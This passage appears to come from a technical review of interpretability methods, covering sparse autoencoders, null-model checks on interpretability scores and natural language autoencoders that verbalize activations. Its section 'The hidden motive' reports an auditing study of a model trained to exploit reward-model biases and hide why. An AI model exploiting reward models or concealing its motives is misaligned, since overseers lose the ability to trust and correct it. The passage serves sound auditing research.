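Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain such a set, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 units on the small language model GPT-2.

Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by adding units from a larger one. If the reconstruction of the network's activation improved, the added unit carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which was now included twice. Units tended to improve the reconstruction when their closest match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity below 0.7, where 1 means identical. By this test, a 768-unit dictionary was incomplete. Of the 1,536 units in a larger dictionary, 657 fell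 below that threshold, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

To test whether dictionary units are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the units of a 49,152-unit dictionary instead of on the model's activations. It described each unit as a combination of about four entries from a list of 2,304. A unit for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a unit's entries, a language model picked the right unit from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The entries also resembled units in ordinary dictionaries about the same size as the list, which suggests that large dictionaries contain combinations of what small ones list separately.

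The experiment shows that a unit can have a clear name and still break down into readable parts. It doesn't show that those parts are the model's real units. The meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder, designed to use few active parts, and it accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the atoms. A readable breakdown of "Einstein" also doesn't show which parts later layers use. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the right units, and advise researchers to try several and choose by the task.

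### What each encoder can isolate

The problems so far have come from the preference for few active units, but the encoder adds further restrictions because it has to compute the strengths in one simple step. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes that step as a projection, which replaces a point with the nearest point in a permitted set. For the ReLU, the permitted set contains all lists without negative numbers. For TopK, the lists must also have no more than k non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines the ReLU with a projection onto lists of zeros and ones that determines which units are on.

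The permitted set affects the region of activations in which a unit is on. For a ReLU or JumpReLU unit, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the unit can pick out a concept cleanly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this and extend it to groups of ReLU units that must all be on together. A group can isolate a cluster surrounded by other clusters, which one unit cannot do. No group can separate a ring from what lies inside it, because any region a group can form that contains the ring also contains its centre. A TopK unit's region has a more flexible shape because it depends on which other units compete with it. But TopK separates concepts mainly by angle, and it gives every concept the same number of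 units.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on data that they had built to violate them:

- **Concepts that no flat boundary separates.** In two dimensions, they placed some clusters close to the origin and others further out. The best ReLU and JumpReLU units reached an F1 score of 1 for an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for an inner one. TopK did rather poorly on both.
- **Concepts of different sizes.** In 128 dimensions, they made five clusters that spread out in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than that cluster's number of directions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more units for the larger clusters.

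They then built an autoencoder, SpaDE, whose assumptions suit both cases. Each unit stores a reference point, and the encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to each point. It negates these distances and finds the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which gives the units' strengths. Squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 give strengths of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The number of active units can vary, and each unit responds to activations near its reference point instead of a whole side of the space. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the first test.

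The results carried over to trained networks. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had units that matched parts of speech perfectly, while the ReLU and JumpReLU units scored lower. The researchers also trained 200-unit autoencoders on DINOv2, an image model, using pictures from ten classes. SpaDE again had the best-matching units in every class and scored a perfect 1 on four of them: tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump.

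These scores measure agreement with labels that people supplied. Zhang and colleagues point out that a unit that looks like a mixture may follow a single pattern that people have no word for, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the unit misrepresents the model. SpaDE also relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it split one cluster into two in the two-dimensional test. All the tests used mutually exclusive concepts, such as tench and gas pump, but concepts can also overlap, as in text about French law, which is both French and legal.

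### Curved concepts

No single direction captures an arrangement such as the circle of weekdays. Four directions (right, up, left and down) can describe every point on a circle, with at most two active at once. Suppose Monday lies at the right-hand end and the other days follow at equal angles. Tuesday then needs a strength of about 0.62 to the right and 0.78 upwards, so two directions are active (an L0 of 2) and their strengths add up to about 1.41 (the L1). With a separate atom for each day, both measures would be 1. If a sparse autoencoder has room for seven atoms, the sparsity penalty therefore favours learning one for each day. Each atom would have an accurate name, but the set would leave out the fact that the days form a circle.

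In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how sparse autoencoders represent such shapes, which they call manifolds. An autoencoder captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of atoms can describe all of it. The autoencoder shatters the manifold if different atoms cover different parts and are rarely active together. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many overlapping atoms are active and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

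They first embedded 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and trained TopK autoencoders with 512 units. Capture was best with about four active units, while fewer led to shattering and more to dilution. In the language model Llama 3.1-8B, they then found curves and surfaces for days, colours, temperatures and years. Moving an activation from the typical point for Wednesday to the one for Thursday smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers, which is evidence that the model uses the arrangement.

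None of the five types of autoencoder trained on Llama captured these shapes compactly. On average, adding units kept improving the copy of a shape well after there were as many units as the shape has dimensions. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders learned some units that responded to the last digit, and so to every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. All the autoencoders in this comparison explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the activations. The shape was therefore largely present in the copies, but someone examining one unit at a time would have missed it.

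To reassemble the pieces, Bhalla and colleagues looked for units that tend to switch on together or that strongly exclude each other. Units for Monday and Tuesday, for example, exclude each other because they belong to the same concept. This method recovered the shapes for temperature and colour without labels, and also found one for degrees of scientific uncertainty. But many units respond to parts of several concepts, which blurs the groups. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround and want tools that look for curved shapes from the start.

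### One token at a time

A further assumption concerns the order of text. The usual loss adds up separate terms for the tokens in a passage. Since a sum of negative logarithms corresponds to a product of probabilities, the prior for the whole passage is

p(z₁, …, z_T) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_T)

where z₁ is now the full list of strengths at the first token. Lubana and colleagues point out what this implies. Before looking at the activations, the prior treats the concepts at one token as irrelevant to those at the next, and it expects the same number of active concepts at the start of a story as at the end.

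In language models, by contrast, Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grows as a passage continues. Up to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations at a token can be predicted from the 500 tokens before it. An autoencoder can still detect the same concept at neighbouring tokens, since their activations are similar, but its prior does not favour this consistency. Lubana and colleagues also prove that if the activations vary locally in more dimensions than the autoencoder has active units, it must switch between sets of units even for nearby activations to copy them accurately.

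An alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention mechanism produces the predictable part from weighted combinations of earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse encoder describes what remains, the novel part. Only the novel part has to be independent from token to token.

They trained Temporal Feature Analysis and several standard autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B's activations over a billion tokens. On web text, Temporal Feature Analysis and the best standard autoencoder had the same normalized error, 0.139, and both explained 79 per cent of the variance. But they described the activations very differently. In stories, the predictable part grouped tokens by event, while standard autoencoders tended to group them by word, putting one "and" with another. In the sentence "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the predictable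 part linked the words according to the correct reading, while the standard autoencoders followed the misleading one. Equal reconstruction error is therefore no evidence that two methods have found the same structure.

The researchers also edited the model's activations. They gave it a long list of words from a random walk on a network of nine words, so that it could learn which words were neighbours. Replacing the predictable part with another word's changed the model's next guesses to match the network for four of the nine words. Such edits worked for none of the words with the standard autoencoders' codes. The success is modest, but it is evidence about what the model uses, which the match with story events does not provide.

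Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that they still assume the novel part is independent. This assumption seems to suit some layers better than others. In a late layer of Llama 3.1-8B, about four fifths of the way through the model, the predictable part no longer dominated. They suggest that a model may discard context there as it settles on the next token. If so, the standard prior could be better for late layers.

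### The same prior with a different seed

The result can change even when the model, data and prior stay the same, because training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed. They paired the units of one autoencoder with those of the other to make the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a unit as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by atom gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

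Only 30 per cent of units were shared between runs for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 units, compared with 42 per cent for the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 32,000. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's units appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap was smaller with larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more units than TopK ones, and earlier work on small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent of units in common. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss, which has many local minima where training can end.

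This extends the sceptical argument beyond priors that people chose because they give readable results, since nobody chooses a seed for that reason. The units found in only one run were harder to label on average, but a clear label does not guarantee that a unit will turn up again. One of these units responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1, but its partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10.

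Counting units may overstate the problem. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each unit was to reappear in another run. The stable units carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they covered regions of the activation space that recurred from run to run. For instance, the autoencoders recovered the same plane but used different directions within it. Bhalla and colleagues offer a similar explanation for curved concepts, since a circle can be cut into arcs in many ways. In both cases the group of units recurs, but the names given to individual units depend partly on the seed.

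### Replacing a wrong prior

Defenders of these tools can accept all this evidence and still be more hopeful, because a prior is a claim about the activations that researchers can check. Lubana and colleagues measured how activations depend on context without a dictionary, and the measurements contradicted the assumption of independence. Hindupur and colleagues predicted which concepts each encoder would miss, confirmed the failures and built an encoder that avoided them. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, the standard prior worked perfectly when features occurred independently. The sceptic's second step, that the activations give no grounds for choosing among descriptions, is therefore too strong, because they can count as evidence against some of the priors used to make that choice.

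This reply weakens the main appeal of autoencoders, which promised a list of the model's concepts without anyone having to say in advance what to look for. To choose the right prior, researchers must already know something about how the concepts are arranged in the activations. Hindupur and colleagues justify their design partly with cases that earlier work had already described, such as the circle of weekdays. A prior fitted to familiar concepts may suit unfamiliar ones badly, and an unsupervised tool is most needed for the unfamiliar ones. Paulo and Belrose accordingly describe a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

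Researchers also judge success by whether they find familiar concepts, as Nelson and colleagues observed, so they may end up replacing priors until the output matches their own vocabulary. Tests that change the model's behaviour help guard against this. They can also settle cases that the activations leave unresolved, such as the choice between the two dictionaries for the red square.

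## Interpretability scores when there is nothing learned to find

Researchers cannot intervene on every unit in a large dictionary, so they often judge the dictionary by an average score, such as how well the units' labels predict when the units are active. A high average may come from concepts the network learned, or from something that would produce the same score in any network. To tell these apart, researchers run the same method on a null model, a comparison system with no learned concepts to find.

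*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. Since the fish had no emotions, the study showed that those analyses could report such regions even when there were no emotions to predict.

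Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80 per cent of units carrying a learned concept pass a labelling test, and so do 76 per cent of units in a network that has learned nothing. By Bayes' rule, a pass then multiplies the odds that a unit carries a learned concept by 0.80/0.76, or about 1.05. The unit may still carry one, but passing the test is very weak evidence that it does.

### Control tasks for probes

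The same problem came up earlier with probes. A probe may predict parts of speech accurately because the activations represent them, or because the probe has memorised which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise. They randomly assigned each word one of 45 tags, so that every "dog" might be tagged 17, and trained probes to predict these tags from the activations of the language model ELMo. Because the tags were random, knowledge of grammar could not help predict them.

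A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a task with random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5.

Hewitt and Liang also probed a network with random weights in the layers above the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words or tokens at the input. The linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy there, compared with 96.6 on ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone therefore gives little sign that ELMo's layer had learned anything about parts of speech. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe on the random network relied more on recognising individual words.

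*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that success on a control task with random tags may not be due to the probe alone, because the activations may contain information that helps with the task. Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses one set of control labels that depends only on a position in the chain of thought, to check that the real probes detect more than position.

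### Labels for an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each:

- the trained network
- the network at the start of training, with its original random weights
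- a network with random numbers in place of all the trained weights, matched to the mean and variance of each weight matrix
- a network randomised in the same way, except that it kept the trained embeddings
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but received a fresh random list in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurred

They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active units per token on several layers of each version and drew 100 units at random from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, labeled each unit based on texts that activated it, then used the label in a test called fuzzing.

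In fuzzing, the judging model sees the label and a set of texts with some tokens marked. In some texts the marked tokens activated the unit, and in others they did not. The judge has to identify the correctly marked texts. The score is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, which equals the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen correctly marked text above a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

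In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of trained and randomised networks about equally well in many settings. Using ten times as much training text did not change the pattern in the two models where the researchers tried it. On Pythia-1B, they trained autoencoders with a very small dictionary and only four active units. These reconstructed the activations clearly less well, but their labels scored about the same.

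The label scores seem to depend mainly on whether a given word always enters the network in the same form. They fell to chance in the noise control, which kept the trained weights and removed only the fixed link between a token and its embedding. The scores stayed high in the randomised networks, which kept a fixed link but not the trained weights.

One unit in the untrained network responded most strongly to the word "trainers", in texts about tennis coaches, simulation equipment and Asics shoes. The labelling model's description began "Nouns denoting people who train others". The unit responded to the word in several senses, but the label named a concept that fits only some of them.

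*Sparse Transformer* (2026) still relies on such a score to compare a network trained to have few active neurons with ordinary networks. One of the ordinary networks scored 0.605, and the paper gives 0.5 as the score for random guessing. The comparison can show that one design is easier to label than another, but a score above 0.5 rules out only lucky guesses by the judge. Scoring a random network also tests how much of the score comes from the text and the network's design.

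### What did separate trained networks from random ones

Heap and colleagues allow that autoencoders may find more in a trained network than in an untrained one. They expected the units found in a trained network to be more abstract, and tested this by measuring how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. Their measure, entropy, is zero if all the activity falls on one token and increases as it spreads over more.

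In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, so units in later layers were less tied to single tokens. In the randomised networks, entropy was usually lower, and units did not become more complex in later layers. For example, a unit in layer 16 of a randomised Pythia-6.9B responded to the word "record", whether the text was about a list of publications or a record level of output. Its entropy was 0.001, and its label scored 0.969. A unit in layer 20 of the trained network responded to parts of surnames such as Dunham and Jolie. Its entropy was 0.639, and its label scored 0.900.

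High entropy alone does not show abstraction, because units in the noise control also responded to many different tokens, but without a pattern that a label could capture. Only the trained networks had units that both responded to a wide variety of tokens and had accurate labels. The average score does not reflect this difference, since an accurate label for one word counts as much as an accurate label for surnames.

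In some settings, label scores were higher for trained networks. Randomised versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and the gap was smaller for larger models. Heap and colleagues used larger dictionaries for larger models, and they suggest that larger dictionaries have more specific units that are easier to classify.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random weights in a one-layer transformer. With random weights, the transformer still yielded many units for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", but the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for the other units.

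The difference was also considerable in networks that had learned board games. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied language models trained on lists of moves from chess and Othello. For chess, they listed 768 facts about the board, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as "there is a knight on f3". They found the unit that best matched each fact, then averaged the F1 scores of these matches.

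Heap and colleagues think language and board games differ in how rare useful concepts are. A concept such as "serendipitous" appears rarely in text, so a method that looks for sparse units can find it, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Another difference is that the list of moves never states the position. To represent whether a knight is still on f3, a network has to combine the move that put it there with later moves, and random weights are unlikely to do this in a way that one unit can capture.

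This test can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one. But it covers only concepts that researchers listed in advance, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that its results are sensitive to their preconceptions.

### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how much the autoencoder itself has to learn to score well. They began with artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 units and a target of 20 active at a time, so its settings matched the data.

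In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. But JumpReLU and two variants of TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. Plain TopK recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

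This space may be more crowded than those in real networks. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 add an error of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 to a reading along any other direction. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that an autoencoder could find the directions, at least when they were equally common. The other designs missed them and still made fairly good copies, so a good copy is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

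The researchers then trained autoencoders on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The atoms keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder keeps its random directions. Only the atoms and the thresholds at which units switch on can change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The atoms can move, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

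One test measured how well the most relevant single unit identified a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Another, called causal editing, replaced some of the unit strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After an ideal edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language of Paris. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active units.

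| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Identifying a concept with one unit (chance is 0.50) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues tested the labels by having a language model predict, from each unit's description, which of 100 texts activated the unit. It was right 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that these tests cannot show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders.

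### How random the baselines are

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but this is true only if we take the best baseline for each test. Of the baselines, the frozen decoder comes closest at identifying concepts but does much worse at causal editing, where the soft-frozen decoder does best. Across models, layers and designs, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on identifying concepts and 20 of 30 on causal editing. It explained significantly more variance in all 30.

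Some of the gaps are small enough to be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran standard tests repeatedly on the same autoencoder and calculated how large a difference between two single runs must be to count as reliable. The threshold was 0.016 for label accuracy and 0.035 for identifying a concept with one unit. By that standard, the 0.02 gap in label accuracy is barely reliable, and the 0.03 gap between the fully trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder is too small to be reliable.

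The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such an atom has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough to score well. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves at most about 0.31 for a learned direction, the concept identification score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The scores therefore seem to depend little on how far the atoms can move.

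The frozen encoder is the stricter comparison for labels, because the encoder determines which texts activate a unit. Only about 30 per cent of its units had labels with an accuracy above 0.7, whereas the average accuracy for the fully trained autoencoder was 0.90. Learning in the encoder therefore makes units easier to label. The random encoder's score of 0.64 for identifying concepts is less surprising, because the test picks the best of tens of thousands of units, and some will match a concept by chance.

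All these baselines used activations from a trained Gemma, so they could benefit from whatever the model had learned. Their results show that an autoencoder can do well on some tests without learning good directions of its own. They do not settle whether the network learned the concepts, a question Heap and colleagues address with random networks.

The tests also differ in how well they rank autoencoders. On artificial data with known features, Chanin found that autoencoders that had recovered the true directions better tended to score higher on identifying a feature from one unit (a rank correlation of 0.70). Another test, which measures how well researchers can remove a misleading association from a probe, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Comparing a score with a null model shows whether the score can detect learning at all, but a score can pass that check and still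 rank autoencoders badly.

### Whether the tool is reading the text

Defenders of autoencoders can accept Heap and colleagues' results and still deny that the method failed. Language is already sparse, since any one passage contains few of the possible words and topics. If a random network preserves this sparse structure, an autoencoder that detects the structure is describing something real.

Heap and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, and the algebra behind it is short. Suppose that the input to a layer is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions for words and the few non-zero entries of z show which words are present. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

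Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the strengths z the same. So if one entry of z stands for "trainers", it is active for the same texts before and after, whatever numbers W contains.

Real networks also have non-linear steps, so the researchers passed artificial data through small random networks with a ReLU. Sparse inputs still produced outputs that an autoencoder could describe with few active units, but unstructured random inputs did too, to almost the same degree. Some of the apparent sparsity may therefore come from the network's design rather than from language, and Heap and colleagues leave open which source matters more.

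To the extent that the sparsity comes from language, the reply is correct, and it also counts against the sceptical argument that the reported concepts belong to the tool's prior. The unit for "trainers" responds to a word that is in the text. But the concept is then a property of the text, and any network that receives the text may carry it. In the equation, z is the same for every W, so we can't learn what training did to W by finding z. An autoencoder can find the same "trainers" unit in a trained model, which may use the word to predict what comes next, and in a random one, which has learned no use for it.

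Results from random networks cast less doubt on units that respond to inputs with no words in common, such as Claude's Golden Gate Bridge unit, which responded to pictures and to texts in different languages. Random weights would be unlikely to make one unit respond to all of these inputs, so the unit probably reflects something that Claude learned. Testing whether Claude uses the unit when reading ordinary text about the bridge requires interventions. Their results also need to be compared with null models because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns, even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

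## Describing activations in words

A sparse autoencoder returns numbered units that somebody still has to name. A verbalizer, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, skips that step. Researchers put an activation into its prompt where a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a description.

A verbalizer has the strongest prior of all these tools. An autoencoder can learn a unit for a pattern that has no name, and when researchers can't find a good label for it, they at least know they are missing something. A verbalizer always returns sentences that a language model is likely to write, and these tend to be fluent and suit the topic whether or not they are true. Räz criticized network dissection because the best label on a fixed list may still be wrong. The sentences a language model is likely to write make up a far longer list, but the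 right description may be missing from that one too.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each one from three copies of the same language model:

- **The target** stays unchanged and supplies the activations, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
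- **The verbalizer** receives one activation h and writes an explanation z, made up of a few short snippets of text.
- **The reconstructor** is cut off at the layer that supplied the activation. It reads only the explanation and produces an estimate, ĥ(z), of the original activation.

The loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖², the squared distance between the activation and its estimate. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activation and 1 if every estimate is perfect.

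The reconstructor can learn directly from this distance, but the verbalizer can't, because word choices, like L0, change in whole steps. The verbalizer instead learns by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. It writes several explanations for each activation, and those that lead to smaller errors receive higher scores.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Nonsense would score perfectly if the reconstructor had learned to decode it. In early experiments that went straight to reinforcement learning, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while the variance explained went up.

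The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They showed Claude snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet broke off. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about the activations. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. The style of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs with bold topic headings, persisted through reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

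A penalty also keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point. It is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. This penalty acts as a prior in the Bayesian sense. If r(z) is the reward for an explanation, β the weight of the penalty and p₀ the verbalizer before reinforcement learning, then for a fixed reconstructor the best possible verbalizer is

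p(z | h) ∝ p₀(z | h) · exp(r(z)/β)

The first factor is the prior, which comes from text written in imitation of Claude. The second rewards accurate reconstruction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an explanation in plain English has a prior probability of 0.01 and an error of 0.30, while a garbled one has a prior probability of 0.000001 and an error of 0.28. If the reward is minus the error and β is 0.01, the smaller error multiplies the odds of the garbled text by about 7, but its prior probability is 10,000 times lower, so the plain English explanation is still more likely. If β is 0.001, the smaller error multiplies those odds by about 485 million, and the garbled text becomes more likely.

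To test whether the two models had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on ordinary meaning. The prior helps keep the explanations fluent, but if a true sentence and a false one are equally likely under it and lead to equally good reconstructions, training does not favor the true one.

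### True themes and false details

Fluent false claims of this kind are called confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text didn't refer to. Such mistakes are common. A later study of the method, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, found that 64 per cent of that verbalizer's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of those about named entities and 24 per cent about details.

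Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the explanations one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Removing a true claim worsened it more on average than removing a false one, and removing a false claim on a related subject worsened it more than removing an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to judge any single claim. True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. They therefore advise reading the explanations for repeated themes rather than for particular statements.

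In the Claude models, the share of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training, although one might expect training to remove them because they contribute less. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased during training, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour.

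### From rabbit to mouse

Researchers can test an explanation by changing it and converting it back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of Claude's activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, before Claude had written any of the next line. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the results and added it to Claude's activation. With a large enough change, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

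This is good evidence that the reconstructor turns words into directions Claude uses. It is weaker evidence about the verbalizer, because the difference depends only on the two texts, which a researcher could have written by hand. The direction might also make Claude write about mice in any context.

A second edit avoids that last problem because the inserted word was not itself the answer. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, Claude gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of direction. The edit therefore seems to have altered how Claude represented the reward. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

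Such edits should be compared with directions made from other problems, as well as with random directions. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) found a mathematics problem where the explanation of one of Gemma's activations appeared to reveal the model's mistake. Editing the mistake out of the explanation and steering with the result led Gemma to the correct answer. But a direction made in the same way from a different problem also produced the correct answer 17 per cent of the time.

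### The hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a verbalizer could reveal something that researchers had trained a model to hide. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had learned from invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so.

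An AI agent then investigated the model and had to establish that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented biases of reward models. The researchers had trained both the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the invented documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents with the verbalizer found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the model's training data. Agents without the verbalizer succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had units for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive that connected them.

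The verbalizer had an advantage, though, because it started as a copy of the audited model and its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. The activation may have represented only "chocolate in a recipe", and the verbalizer may have added the connection to reward models from its weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept much of this and interpret the result as drawing out knowledge that the audited model already had.

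For an auditor, it hardly matters whether the verbalizer drew on the activations or on its own memory, because the audited model had the knowledge either way. But it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which concepts the model was using when it wrote the recipe. Verbalizers trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and earlier work with sparse autoencoders had also failed to find the reward-model concept in later layers. This suggests that the activations contributed, since memory alone would not obviously produce a difference between layers. A verbalizer that started from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a stronger test, because it would know what reward models are but would never have seen the invented study.

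### Whose knowledge the words express

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues had already examined this problem in two earlier kinds of verbalizer. They call information privileged if someone can find it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model and reading its answers. The first method, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into an ordinary language model without further training. The second, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), trains a model to answer questions about activations.

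The researchers began with questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses. They compared each verbalizer with the same language model given the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question.

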